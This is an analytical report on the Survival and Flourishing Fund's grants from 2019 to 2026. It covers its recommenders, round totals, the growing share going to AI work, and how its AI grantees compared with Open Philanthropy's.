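A change in grants from one round to the next can look like a change in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's priorities when the fund has only recruited different recommenders. The *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) names six of the twelve recommenders, and the 2025 announcement names nine.

| Track | Named in 2024 | Named in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
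| Main | Scott Alexander, Benjamin Todd, Deger Turan | Malo Bourgon, Nate Soares, Nathan Labenz, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh |
| Freedom | Zvi Mowshowitz, Nell Watson | Zvi Mowshowitz, Nell Watson |
| Fairness | Irene Solaiman | Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Bálint Gyevnár, Irene Solaiman |

None of the named Main Track recommenders from 2024 reappear in 2025, although some of the anonymous ones could have served twice. The track's recommendations for CAIS fell from $1,050,000 to $210,000, even though its total rose from $11.78 million to $14.97 million and its support for Lightcone nearly tripled. The lists don't show whether CAIS had become a worse use of money or the new recommenders would have given it less in 2024 as well.

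The Freedom Track is a better comparison because at least two of its three recommenders were the same in both years. It recommended $54,000 for MIRI in 2024 and $1,561,000 in 2025, so new recommenders probably don't explain the whole increase. The track directed about four times as much money in 2025, but its support for MIRI rose 29-fold. MIRI was also preparing its first fundraiser in six years, and SFF had just introduced Matching Pledges, which improved an applicant's results in the software.

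Some recommenders return in later years. Mowshowitz served in 2021, 2024, 2025 and 2026. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, returned after a year away, announcing in the blog's *Open Thread 428* that he would help evaluate the 2026 Main Round. Liron Shapira wrote in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (2026) that he was one of six people on that year's Main Track. Before the round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund had publicly asked for suggestions of new recommenders. Support that lasts through several changes of recommenders is better evidence of a stable preference than one large grant, though that preference might be Tallinn's.

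### Open Philanthropy's database

Open Philanthropy published more useful descriptions than SFF. In July 2025, its grants database listed each grant's title, organization, focus area, amount and date. The titles often identify the work. For example, Open Philanthropy gave the University of Maryland $1,721,079 under the focus area "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" for an "LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark", a test of what language models can do in computer security. SFF would probably have called this general support of a lab. Open Philanthropy also made general support grants, so its titles don't always show what work was funded.

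Some grant titles in Open Philanthropy's database show that it was ending its support. It labeled a $55,000 grant to Animal Nepal an "Exit Grant", for example, and SFF has no equivalent label. But when an organization's entries stop without such a label, the database doesn't show why, and neither do SFF's lists. The last grant may have covered several years, the organization may not have wanted another, or staff may have rejected its application.

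Searching by focus area can also miss relevant grants. Open Philanthropy listed $602,000 for the operating costs of EA Funds under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", so a search limited to the AI focus area would miss it. EA Funds houses the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports a lot of AI safety work.

### Sorting grants by topic

SFF doesn't assign focus areas, so outsiders must. The person who counted the 2025 grants by cause area looked briefly at the websites of 89 organizations and placed each in one or two areas, based on its work over the previous two years. The low estimate for an area counts only grants to organizations that clearly work mainly in it. The high estimate adds the full grant of any organization that works partly in it, and the best guess is halfway between the two.

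The low and high estimates differ from the best guess by about 4% for AI, 12% for biosecurity, and about 81% for other global catastrophic risks, a category so small that a few ambiguous grants make a big difference. These ranges cover uncertainty about organizations with mixed work, but not mistakes about what an organization does. The author would be extremely surprised if correcting such mistakes moved any category by more than a few percent.

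That seems reasonable for the AI total. But the count uses recommended amounts, including the $9.71 million that depended on outside donations. It also puts mathematical theory, lobbying and tests of AI models in the same category, so it can't show whether SFF favored one AI agenda over another.

The same person's earlier tally of the 2024 round was rougher. It gave most organizations a single guessed topic, with labels such as "AI?" and "Misc, some AI". Listing a grant under its fiscal sponsor can also cause mistakes. The tally put $520,000 to one sponsor, Players Philanthropy Fund, under "Other", but SFF's current list shows that the money was for the Tarbell Fellowship, which trains journalists to cover AI.

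### What counts as sustaining something

With records like these, it would be easy to find an organization that Open Philanthropy stopped funding, notice a later SFF grant, and conclude that SFF had rescued it. The word "sustained" should require evidence of four things:

1. Another funder withdrew, and there is a date for the withdrawal.
2. SFF money continued to arrive after that date.
3. The money was a material share of the budget.
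4. The work itself went on.

Meeting the first condition requires a statement from the funder or grantee, an exit grant, or a multi-year grant that ended without renewal. The date of the last grant is not enough. For the second condition, a Speculation Grant counts when SFF pays it, and a Matching Pledge counts when the organization meets the pledge's terms.

Any cutoff for a material share is arbitrary, but a tenth of a year's spending is a reasonable minimum, since most organizations could absorb a smaller loss by delaying a hire or drawing on savings. SFF gave MIRI $54,000 in 2024, which was less than 1% of the $6 million MIRI tried to raise the following year and could hardly have kept it going. The $1,607,000 SFF gave in 2025 was about 27% of that target. But a fundraising target is only a proxy for a budget, and projects with fiscal sponsors often publish no accounts of their own.

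The fourth condition applies to the agenda. SFF has helped sustain an agenda if a researcher leaves a failing organization and continues the same work elsewhere with SFF's money. If an organization survives by switching to other work, SFF has sustained the organization, but the old agenda may have ended. Even when all four conditions are met, another donor might have kept the work going without SFF.

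## What has the fund supported since 2019?

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributed about $2 million in the last quarter of 2019 and expects to distribute $63.64 million from its 2026 Main Round. Most of the money in recent rounds has gone to AI work of very different kinds. In 2025, about half of the AI money went to policy research and advocacy, roughly three times the amount that went to technical research on AI systems. Less than a tenth went to theory.

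### Round by round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* gives most of the totals below, along with the estimates SFF published before each round. It starts with the last quarter of 2019, so it has no figure for the fund's first round.

| Round | Estimate beforehand | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, third quarter | not found | not found |
| 2019, fourth quarter | $1–2 million | $2.01 million |
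| 2020, first half | $0.8–1.5 million | $1.82 million |
| 2020, second half | $2.5–3 million | $3.63 million |
| 2021, first half | $9–10 million | $9.76 million |
| 2021, second half | $8–12 million | $9.61 million |
| 2022, first half | $5–10 million | $8.06 million |
| 2022, second half | $8 million | $10 million |
| 2023, first half | $10 million | $21 million |
| 2023, second half | $9–21 million | $21.29 million |
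| 2024 | $5–15 million | $19.86 million |
| 2024, AI hardware | $1–4 million | $4.1 million |
| 2025 | $10–20 million | $34.92 million |
| 2026, Main Round | $14–28 million | $63.64 million |

No round has fallen below its estimate, and every round since late 2022 has exceeded it. The 2026 Main Round was more than twice the top of its estimated range and larger than all the rounds from late 2019 through 2022 combined, which totaled $44.9 million.

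SFF held two rounds a year from 2020 to 2023, so yearly totals show its growth better than the totals for each round. They were $5.4 million in 2020, $19.4 million in 2021, $18.1 million in 2022 and $42.3 million in 2023. The 2023 total includes the grants from Lightspeed, which, according to *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, had about five evaluators and an application meant to take an hour or two.

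Grants in 2024 totaled about $40.6 million, close to the year before. That includes the Initiative Committee's grants. The two rounds alone total $24 million, which would make it look as if funding had fallen.

Individual grants have grown too. The table shows the number of entries, the median recommendation and the three largest recommendations for each of the last three annual lists. These are recommended amounts, not payments.

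| Round | Entries | Median | Largest recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 80 | $144,000 | Center for AI Safety Action Fund ($1.62 million), Center for AI Safety ($1.15 million), Centre for Long-Term Resilience ($1.08 million) |
| 2025 | 88 | $240,000 | AI Futures Project ($2.04 million), AI Policy Institute ($1.64 million), MIRI ($1.61 million) |
| 2026, Main Round | 115 | $329,000 | Lightcone Infrastructure ($3.68 million), Oath Technologies ($2.98 million), Atlas Computing ($2.78 million) |

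The ten largest recommendations made up 41% of the money in 2024, 38% in 2025 and 35% in 2026, and no organization was in the top three in more than one of those years. SFF has therefore used its larger budgets to support more organizations and to give the typical one more, without concentrating the money on a few.

### How AI came to dominate

In its first years, SFF gave small sums to existential-risk institutes, longevity research and projects for the communities around effective altruism. The person who later counted the 2025 grants by cause remembers nuclear risk and preparation for catastrophes of any kind also playing a larger role then, but this is only an impression, and nobody seems to have made a comparable count for the early rounds.

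The first round of 2021 was almost three times the size of the one before it, but good applications were scarce that year, and most of the money in the second round went to organizations with effective altruism branding. When Mowshowitz returned as a recommender in 2024, he found plenty of worthy applicants, and by 2025 many of the best were starting to need more money than SFF could give them. The later growth therefore reflects a larger field as well as an increase in Tallinn's wealth.

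AI received about $15 million in 2024, somewhat over 70% of the round, according to a rough outside tally. A more careful count for 2025 found that AI received $29.4 million of the $34.2 million total, or 86%, while biosecurity received $2.6 million and everything else about $2.3 million. The change in method may explain some of the apparent rise in AI's share, but the near doubling in dollars is harder to explain that way. Many organizations that SFF had funded before also moved mainly into AI work, which accounts for some of the change.

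Funding for biosecurity also grew. Grants to SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA to stop people from buying the ingredients of a dangerous pathogen, rose from $128,000 in 2024 to $1.5 million in 2025. Grants to SecureBio, a biosecurity group that is also SecureDNA's fiscal sponsor, rose from $254,000 to $754,000. The Main Track supplied almost all of the 2025 money for both.

The range of AI work widened in 2024, when the Survival and Flourishing Fund introduced the Freedom and Fairness Tracks. About 93% of the Fairness Track's $2.26 million went to nine recipients that neither of the other tracks funded. Five were university groups, including Emma Pierson's at Berkeley ($365,000) and the AI Governance Lab at Brown ($326,000). The track's largest grant, $419,000, was for the AI Objectives Institute. The fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) had listed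 the institute for $492,000. It was not on the 2025 list but was listed again in 2026, for $312,000.

### Where the 2025 AI money went

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended more than $1 million each for eight organizations in 2025. The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of how advanced AI might develop, got the largest amount, $2.04 million. The AI Policy Institute, which polls Americans about AI and presses for regulation, got $1.64 million, and MIRI got $1.61 million. The other five, in descending order, were SecureDNA, Lightcone Infrastructure ($1.31 million), Palisade Research ($1.13 million), a policy center at the RAND Corporation ($1.02 million) and PIBBSS ($1.01 million). Palisade tests whether AI models can do dangerous things such as hacking, and shows the results to policymakers and the public.

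Any breakdown by type of work involves judgment. The rule for the next table is that each grant counts in full toward whatever the recipient mainly did in 2025, even if it did other things too. The categories are:

- **Technical research:** experiments on AI systems, tests of what they can do, and tools for making them safer or more secure.
- **Theory:** mathematical and conceptual work that doesn't depend mainly on such experiments.
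- **Policy research:** analysis of what governments and companies should do, including work on standards.
- **Advocacy:** attempts to change laws, corporate behavior or public opinion, including public education and legal action.
- **Journalism and forecasting:** reporting on AI and predicting its development.
- **Field-building:** training, connecting or hosting people who work on AI safety.

| Type of work | Entries | Amount | Share of AI money | Largest recipients |
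|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy research | 23 | $8.3 million | 28% | RAND, Foundation for American Innovation, GovAI |
| Advocacy | 10 | $6.4 million | 22% | AI Policy Institute, MIRI, Center for AI Safety Action Fund |
| Technical research | 13 | $4.4 million | 15% | Palisade Research, FAR AI, METR |
| Field-building | 11 | $3.7 million | 13% | Lightcone Infrastructure, PIBBSS, Singapore AI Safety Hub |
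| Journalism and forecasting | 4 | $3.7 million | 13% | AI Futures Project, Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, Metaculus |
| Theory | 10 | $2.7 million | 9% | Alignment of Complex Systems, Eisenstat Research Program, John Wentworth |

These 71 entries total $29.4 million. The other 17 include three biosecurity grants totaling $2.3 million and ten grants for other causes totaling $1.5 million. The remaining four, worth $1.2 million, are too obscure to classify with confidence. The largest is $564,000 for a project called Medronho.

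Several organizations could reasonably be put in a different category. Moving Palisade to advocacy would cut technical research to $3.3 million. The Alignment of Complex Systems group studies how AI systems and people behave when many of them interact. It does some experiments, and moving it to technical research would leave $2.0 million for theory. Policy research and advocacy are the hardest categories to separate, because think tanks usually want someone to act on their papers, so the combined total for those two, $14.7 million, is more reliable than either figure alone.

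Theory's small share of the funding also supported more people than its size suggests. Apart from the Alignment of Complex Systems group and the Eisenstat program, the theory grants averaged about $180,000, and several were for work led by a single researcher. A modest grant can cover much of a small theory agenda because a theorist mostly needs a salary, while a group like METR also has to hire engineers.

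The three Freedom Track recommenders supplied about 60% of the money for both theory and advocacy, though they directed only 41% of the round. The Fairness Track recommended nothing for theory. Theorists and campaigners do not seem to have won this support by presenting their work as protecting freedom, since applications that targeted freedom alone received only $1.11 million from all the recommenders together. The largest share, $18.91 million, went to applications that targeted neither freedom nor fairness. In practice, the Freedom Track recommenders acted as a second general panel with its own preferences. The 2025 support for theory and advocacy depended heavily on those three people and on how much Tallinn trusted them.

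### What another $15 million would have bought

The Survival and Flourishing Fund also reran the 2025 simulation with more money. It allocated an extra $5 million using the curves that Tallinn had already drawn for the recommenders. The curves didn't extend beyond that amount, so it divided the next $10 million among the recommenders in proportions based on them. It published the results only where the additional amount was at least $100,000 or 10% of the applicant's basic request.

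The published list mostly names the charities that received grants, and a charity that sponsors several projects can appear more than once. This table shows some of the clearest entries.

| Recipient | Recommended in 2025 | Added with $5 million more | Added with $15 million more |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | $548,000 | $220,000 | $1,210,000 |
| SecureBio, including SecureDNA | $2,254,000 | $780,000 | $950,000 |
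| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $772,000 | $90,000 | $840,000 |
| Manifold for Charity | $0 | $580,000 | $780,000 |
| FAR AI | $919,000 | $250,000 | $610,000 |
| International Association for Safe and Ethical AI | $0 | $360,000 | $510,000 |
| Palisade Research | $1,133,000 | $40,000 | $460,000 |
| Timaeus | $276,000 | $100,000 | $450,000 |
| AI Futures Project | $2,035,000 | $20,000 | $220,000 |

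SecureBio would have received most of its additional money from the first $5 million and little after that, while METR would have received $990,000 of its $1.21 million from the last $10 million. The recommenders apparently saw better uses for the first extra dollars but thought METR could use a lot more once those were funded.

Two organizations that received nothing in the actual round would have received almost a fifth of the first $5 million. They were Manifold for Charity, the charity behind the grantmaking platform Manifund, and the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which brings together researchers and policymakers. An applicant with a zero in the 2025 results may therefore have narrowly missed out.

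The largest recipients got close to as much as the recommenders thought they could use. If the fund had given out another $15 million, the AI Futures Project would have received 11% more. The charity that receives the AI Policy Institute's grants would have got $70,000 of the extra money and MIRI $160,000, though some or all of MIRI's share could have been for a project it sponsors. Together these three organizations got 15% of the actual round but would have received at most 3% of the extra money. The extra money would have shifted the portfolio toward AI model testing, biosecurity and some groups that the actual round left out.

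The list only partly predicted the following year's results. METR's recommendation rose to $2.2 million in 2026, more than it would have received under the simulation. Manifold for Charity and the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI don't appear in the 2026 results.

### The 2026 Main Round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $20–40 million across all its 2026 rounds, but the Main Round alone exceeded that range because Moskovitz had joined as a Funder. The list on the fund's home page adds up to about $34.1 million from Tallinn, almost exactly the amount listed for him in 2025, so nearly all the year-on-year growth came from Moskovitz.

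The ten largest recommendations show how unevenly the two of them split the bill.

| Recipient | Tallinn | Tallinn, if matched | Moskovitz | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $178,000 | $493,000 | $3,011,000 | $3,682,000 |
| Oath Technologies | $2,732,000 | $0 | $243,000 | $2,975,000 |
| Atlas Computing | $2,049,000 | $0 | $727,000 | $2,776,000 |
| METR | $775,000 | $1,426,000 | $0 | $2,201,000 |
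| Effective Institutions Project | $133,000 | $336,000 | $1,723,000 | $2,192,000 |
| AI Alignment Foundation | $29,000 | $277,000 | $1,541,000 | $1,847,000 |
| Palisade Research | $482,000 | $0 | $1,360,000 | $1,842,000 |
| Oxford China Policy Lab | $149,000 | $206,000 | $1,246,000 | $1,601,000 |
| Alignment of Complex Systems | $730,000 | $228,000 | $622,000 | $1,580,000 |
| PauseAI Global | $1,017,000 | $0 | $480,000 | $1,497,000 |

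A small amount from one Funder doesn't necessarily mean he has lost interest, because he has less reason to give when the other makes a large grant. Biosecurity may be an example. Tallinn's recommendations for SecureBio and SecureDNA fell from $2.25 million in 2025 to $61,000 in 2026, but Moskovitz's came to $1.56 million, so the combined total for the two projects fell by less than a third.

Four hardware and security projects on the 2026 list (Trustless TEE, TamperSec, Security Level 5 and Ulyssean) got a total of about $2.5 million. TamperSec's grant is for hardware that helps verify how people use AI and protects model weights, the files that contain a trained model. These grants continue the interest behind the 2024 hardware round, and Shapira lists chips with automatic shutdown and reporting conditions among Tallinn's priorities.

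PauseAI Global, which campaigns for an international halt to the development of more powerful AI, got $1.5 million, about two-thirds of it from Tallinn. It was not on the 2024 or 2025 lists. Three of the eight organizations that got more than $1 million in 2025 (the AI Policy Institute, MIRI and RAND) have no entry of their own in 2026, so funding for advocacy did not simply grow with the size of the round.

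Longevity grants returned on a larger scale, with the Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation and Less Death getting $2.1 million together, about 90% of it from Moskovitz. Funding for ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe, rose from $30,000 to $673,000, again mostly with Moskovitz's money. Even so, recipients with no obvious connection to AI account for only about $5.5 million, or 9% of the money on the 2026 list. Another $3 million went to organizations that could be counted either way. AI's share therefore seems to have stayed about where it was in 2025.

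### Climate, animals and human enhancement

SFF set up its three 2026 theme rounds to support work that its earlier rounds may have overlooked. Each round has an estimated budget of $2–4 million from Tallinn. None requires a connection to AI, though SFF describes all three partly in terms of AI.

The climate round covers areas such as alternative energy, carbon capture and ecosystem restoration. SFF calls AI's present effect on the global environment tiny but thinks it could become much larger, for better or worse. The case for the animal welfare round is that people's treatment of animals today may influence how AI systems treat sentient beings later. The human self-enhancement round is for technical research on enhancing people's bodies and minds, and for philosophical research on how to use the results. SFF hopes that more intelligent humans could keep pace with AI and avoid being replaced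 by it.

If all three rounds reached the top of their estimates, they would add $12 million, about 16% of the year's total. Funding would then be broader than in 2025, although AI would still receive most of the money. SFF expected to announce the results by the end of November 2026, but its home page lists only the Main Round's results.

The corporation that runs SFF is also offering a prize of $5–20 million for getting leading AI companies to inspect one another's security before they deploy new models. The inspections would look for risks such as leaks from a lab or a model escaping its developers' closed environment. According to SFF, Tallinn will contribute at least $5 million, which is more than any organization got in the 2026 Main Round.

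## How did its grantees differ from Open Philanthropy's?

The two funders had many AI grantees in common. SFF recommended $30.6 million for its 27 largest AI recipients in 2024 and 2025. At least $10.5 million of that went to organizations that Open Philanthropy also supported, and at least $9.4 million went to organizations it had stopped funding or hadn't funded recently. The other $10.7 million went to eleven recipients whose history with Open Philanthropy is unresolved, so the portion that went to shared grantees could be between 34% and 69%.

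### Matching the two lists

The 27 recipients include every AI recipient for which the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended at least $500,000 in its 2024 or 2025 round, except Medronho, whose work is too obscure to classify. The totals combine both years and include Matching Pledges but exclude grants from the Initiative Committee. These recipients account for about two-thirds of SFF's AI money in the two rounds.

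An organization counts as shared if Open Philanthropy had funded it, or the same project under another name, and nothing suggests that the support had ended by early 2025. Exit grants don't count. The evidence is a grant record or a statement by someone in a position to know. A recipient with neither is unresolved, since failing to find a grant is weak evidence that none exists.

| Status at Open Philanthropy | Recipients | SFF, 2024 and 2025 |
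|---|---|---|
| Funded, no sign of withdrawal (10) | Centre for Long-Term Resilience, FAR AI, GovAI, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Longview Philanthropy, MATS, Palisade Research, RAND, Safe AI Forum, Tarbell | $10.5 million |
| Support ended, or none recently (6) | Center for AI Safety (CAIS), CAIS Action Fund, Foundation for American Innovation, Lightcone Infrastructure, METR, MIRI | $9.4 million |
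| Unresolved (11) | ACS, AI Futures Project, AI Objectives Institute, AI Policy Institute, AI Risk Mitigation Fund, CivAI, Eisenstat Research Program, Encode, Metaculus, Oxford China Policy Lab, PIBBSS | $10.7 million |

Names are probably the biggest source of error in comparing the two funders' grantees. Open Philanthropy gave $575,000 for the Tarbell Fellowship to a charity called Training for Good. SFF lists the grantee as the Tarbell Fellowship in 2024 and as the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism in 2025. The Foundation for American Innovation received its 2024 grant under the name Lincoln Network.

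Fiscal sponsors can create false matches too. Both funders send money to BERI for several unrelated projects, so a match on its name means little. Even when both funders support the same organization, their grants may have different purposes. Open Philanthropy gave the Norwegian think tank Langsikt $484,000 over two years for work on foreign aid, while SFF gave it $199,000 for general support.

Open Philanthropy listed EA Funds and MATS, which pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". It also listed some of the Effective Institutions Project's AI governance work there. The AI focus area's name changed from "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence" to "Navigating Transformative AI" in October 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (2025).

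Some grants don't appear in the database. The *AI safety funder bulletin* counted Coefficient Giving's public AI grants for 2025 but had no figure for the private ones. Open Philanthropy also told applicants that it might share strong proposals with more than 20 other donors, so an organization could get money on its advice without any coming from Good Ventures.

Most of these problems hide matches, so the true overlap is probably above the 34% minimum.

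### The grantees they shared

GovAI relied heavily on Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's *Centre for the Governance of AI* lists four grants from November 2024 to February 2025 worth $4.4 million, and Open Philanthropy had given it another $2.5 million earlier in 2024. SFF recommended no money for GovAI in 2024 and $756,000 in 2025.

The difference was even larger for MATS. Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research — General Support* records a two-year, $23.6 million grant from Open Philanthropy in May 2025. Per year, that is about 41 times SFF's 2025 recommendation. The wiki marks this entry as failing its source check, so the figure is uncertain. But Open Philanthropy also gave MATS $660,000 for a single winter cohort's research, more than SFF recommended for MATS in either round.

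Both funders also supported RAND and FAR AI. *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen's essay on Open Philanthropy's strategy, lists RAND among the groups it had funded. In *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, Benjamin Todd (2025) says that Open Philanthropy funded FAR AI, though probably not enough. METR is the exception among the best-known technical groups. Todd, an SFF recommender in 2024, says METR had received nothing from Open Philanthropy recently.

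The next table compares SFF's two-year totals with known Open Philanthropy grants to fifteen shared recipients, seven of them below the $500,000 threshold. Open Philanthropy may have given some recipients more than the table lists. Two more of the table's figures come from copies of grant records, Longterm Wiki's *Palisade Research — General Support (2024)* and *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — AI Risk Management Frameworks (2024)*.

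| Recipient | SFF, 2024 and 2025 | Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|
| Palisade Research | $1,719,000 | $1.68 million |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $1,648,000 | $5.12 million over three years |
| Tarbell | $1,303,000 | $575,000 |
| MATS | $928,000 | $23.65 million over two years |
| Simon Institute for Longterm Governance | $764,000 | $1.46 million over two years |
| GovAI | $756,000 | $6.94 million in five grants |
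| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | $755,000 | $828,000 |
| Timaeus | $619,000 | $1.56 million in two grants |
| Safe AI Forum | $580,000 | $1.17 million in two grants |
| Effective Institutions Project | $523,000 | $400,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $522,000 | $1.70 million |
| Global Shield | $424,000 | $2.32 million over two years |
| Apollo Research | $251,000 | $2.18 million |
| Good Ancestors | $171,000 | $580,000 over two years |
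| BERI's collaboration with the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity | $141,000 | $713,000 |

Open Philanthropy's figure is larger for twelve of the fifteen. SFF was still a substantial second donor to several of them, and Palisade and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy got similar amounts from both funders. Todd says organizations that Good Ventures was willing to fund often got 80% of their money from it, so a second donor could make them less dependent on one foundation.

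SFF's grants may sometimes have brought recipients more money from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience — General Support* (2024) describes an offer to match the centre's other fundraising one-to-one, up to about $4 million, on top of Open Philanthropy's own three-year grant. If SFF's grants counted toward the match, each dollar from SFF would have brought the centre another from Open Philanthropy, up to the limit.

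The seven smaller recipients in the table are part of a sample of eleven. Both funders also supported AI Standards Lab and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, bringing the total for shared recipients in the sample to $3.7 million. The other two are Langsikt, which matches in name but not in the work funded, and FABRIC, which runs summer camps for talented teenagers and had received an exit grant. The sample includes only organizations whose status is clear from public records, and a grant is much easier to document than the absence of one, so nine matches out of eleven overstates how often the two funders supported the same small organizations.

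### Dropped, declined, or no known application

Only four of the six large recipients without continuing Open Philanthropy support had clearly or probably lost it. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety exit grant October 2023* (2023) records $1,866,559 for CAIS, enough for about one more year of operations. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-center think tank, got $552,500 in 2023 and then a final $423,500, which Good Ventures' *Foundation for American Innovation — Exit Grant* (2024) dates to July 2024.

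The evidence for Lightcone and MIRI is less direct. Todd says Good Ventures had recently stopped funding the rationality community, a movement focused on clear reasoning that grew partly around LessWrong, and he names both organizations. He was well placed to know, but he doesn't give dates or identify the final grants.

SFF recommended $6.2 million for these four over the two rounds, or about a fifth of the money for its 27 largest AI recipients. It also recommended $85,000 for FABRIC, of which $75,000 depended on outside donations. Open Philanthropy's *FABRIC general support 2024* (2024) records a much larger final grant of $582,000.

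CAIS Action Fund and METR, which account for another $3.1 million, belong in the group with no known application to Open Philanthropy. Todd says neither was getting Open Philanthropy money, but there is no public record that either had asked for any and been refused. Open Philanthropy had dropped the Action Fund's sister organization, but the Action Fund is a separate legal entity with no known earlier grant from Open Philanthropy. According to Todd, METR had enough money for the short term, so it may not have needed a grant.

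The remaining group is the organizations Open Philanthropy declined, but no cases are confirmed, and neither funder publishes its rejections. The best evidence is Todd's remark that Open Philanthropy considered most agent foundations work below its funding bar. This probably applies to some of the theorists SFF supported, but Todd doesn't name them, and some may never have applied to Open Philanthropy because they had heard it wasn't interested in their field.

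### Theory and independent researchers

In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $1.7 million for people and groups working in or near agent foundations. The largest amounts were $593,000 for the Eisenstat Research Program and $258,000 for John Wentworth. Another $140,000 was for the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory. If Todd is right about the funding bar, Open Philanthropy would have turned down most of this work.

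Open Philanthropy did fund other mathematical research. It gave two and a half times as much as SFF did to Timaeus, which uses singular learning theory, the study of the geometry of learning problems, to work out how training data and a model's design affect what the model learns. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* also lists a grant to the University of Texas at Austin for research on AI safety and computational complexity, the theory of how hard problems are for computers to solve. So the two funders disagreed about agent foundations more than about theory in general.

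SFF also seems to have given more to researchers outside any large organization. In 2025 it recommended $690,000 for work led by Wentworth, David Lorell and James Payor. Open Philanthropy funded independent alignment research too. The grant described in its *Adam Jermyn independent AI alignment research* was only $19,231, though one grant isn't enough to tell what was typical.

### Advocacy and right-of-center policy work

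At least 37% of the money SFF recommended for AI advocacy in 2025 went to groups that Open Philanthropy wasn't funding. Those groups, MIRI and CAIS Action Fund, got $2.4 million of the $6.4 million total. The AI Policy Institute got another $1.6 million, but it is unclear whether Open Philanthropy was funding it.

Open Philanthropy did not object to advocacy in general. It paid Global Shield to press for measures against global catastrophic risks in the United States and Australia, and Good Ancestors to do similar work in Australia. It also gave $3 million over two years to the Center for Responsible Innovation, whose work includes promoting AI as a political issue. Berger and Oehlsen also praise proposals, such as California's SB 53, to make large AI developers adopt certain safety practices.

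MIRI, which is campaigning against the race to superintelligence, is asking for much more than that. The funders probably differed most on groups that wanted to stop or severely restrict AI development, but MIRI is the only large, clear example in these two rounds. PauseAI Global didn't appear on SFF's list until 2026.

The evidence on right-of-center groups is also thin. Todd says Good Ventures had stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks, but he names only the Foundation for American Innovation, which is also the only clear example of such a group among SFF's large AI recipients. Open Philanthropy had given the foundation $976,000 by the time it stopped funding it, and SFF recommended $1.3 million over its next two rounds. The two funders therefore differed over one think tank, and perhaps over a category if Todd's account is correct.

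### University research and experiments on AI models

Open Philanthropy put far more into university research on AI models than the Survival and Flourishing Fund did. It lists two-year grants of $2 million to Mila, a research institute in Montreal; $1.1 million to David Bau's group at Northeastern University, which tries to interpret the inner workings of language models; and $880,000 for a project at Stanford.

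Several other grants paid for benchmarks. Besides the University of Maryland's cybersecurity test, these included benchmarks for AI research and development at Princeton and for chemistry at Friedrich Schiller University Jena. Together with the first three grants, they total $7.4 million, compared with the $4.4 million SFF recommended for all its technical research recipients in 2025.

SFF also funded universities. It recommended $101,000 in 2025 for a University of Toronto group that works on language models and AI safety, and $170,000 for Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab at Cornell. These grants were much smaller than Open Philanthropy's, and many of SFF's university recipients got their money through the Fairness Track.

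Both funders supported experimental work. SFF's largest technical grantees were Palisade, FAR AI and METR, all of which run experiments on AI models. The clearer difference is that Open Philanthropy paid for substantial research programs inside universities, while most of SFF's technical money went to independent nonprofits.

### What other analyses found

Stephen McAleese's *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, last updated in January 2025, uses the funders' own databases to add up grants for work on the risks of advanced AI. It leaves out subjects such as privacy, fairness and jobs. By its count, Open Philanthropy spent $63.6 million on AI safety in 2024, which was 57% of the estimated $111.2 million from all the sources it includes. SFF spent $13.2 million, or 12%.

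The SFF figure is close to the $15 million in a rougher tally of the same round. The Open Philanthropy figure is much harder to reconcile with the $168 million that Coefficient Giving later reported committing in 2024, which is more than two and a half times as much. The $168 million includes security and training for new people in the field, and may include unpublished grants. An analysis based on the public AI category could therefore miss more than half of that total.

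*Brief analysis of OP technical AI safety funding*, written in late 2024, sorts the grants in the AI focus area of Open Philanthropy's database, excluding policy work and relying mostly on grant titles. By its count, technical grants for 2024 came to $28 million, of which 68% was for evaluations and benchmarks. Most of that money came from one request for proposals.

Excluding evaluations, Open Philanthropy's technical safety funding fell from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023 and a projected $10.8 million in 2024, a drop of 83% in two years. On these numbers, Open Philanthropy spent less in 2024 on technical safety research other than evaluations than SFF spent on AI as a whole. But the count has some large gaps. It would miss MATS because the database puts that program in a different focus area. It also counts the whole of a multi-year grant in the year it was awarded, which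 exaggerates the changes from year to year.

The low level of spending didn't last. Peter Favaloro, who worked on Open Philanthropy's technical grants, agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had limited them, and Berger and Oehlsen describe a later $40 million request for technical proposals. Coefficient Giving's AI commitments had roughly doubled by 2025, so the late-2024 analysis is a poor guide to what it funds now.

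Todd's post covers both funders but relies on his own knowledge and estimates. He thought Good Ventures supplied more than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety. He guessed that organizations it wouldn't support could reach only about a quarter of the available money, and that in SFF's 2024 round they had to look 1.5 to 3 times as cost-effective to get the same marginal dollar.

Todd's list of neglected areas also includes digital sentience, high school outreach and many think tanks outside the United States, though he says some areas on the list were underfunded rather than excluded. Open Philanthropy did fund some of this work, including $76,382 for an essay contest open to high school students. Its grants to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain (one of Todd's examples), the Simon Institute in Switzerland and Good Ancestors in Australia were larger than SFF's.

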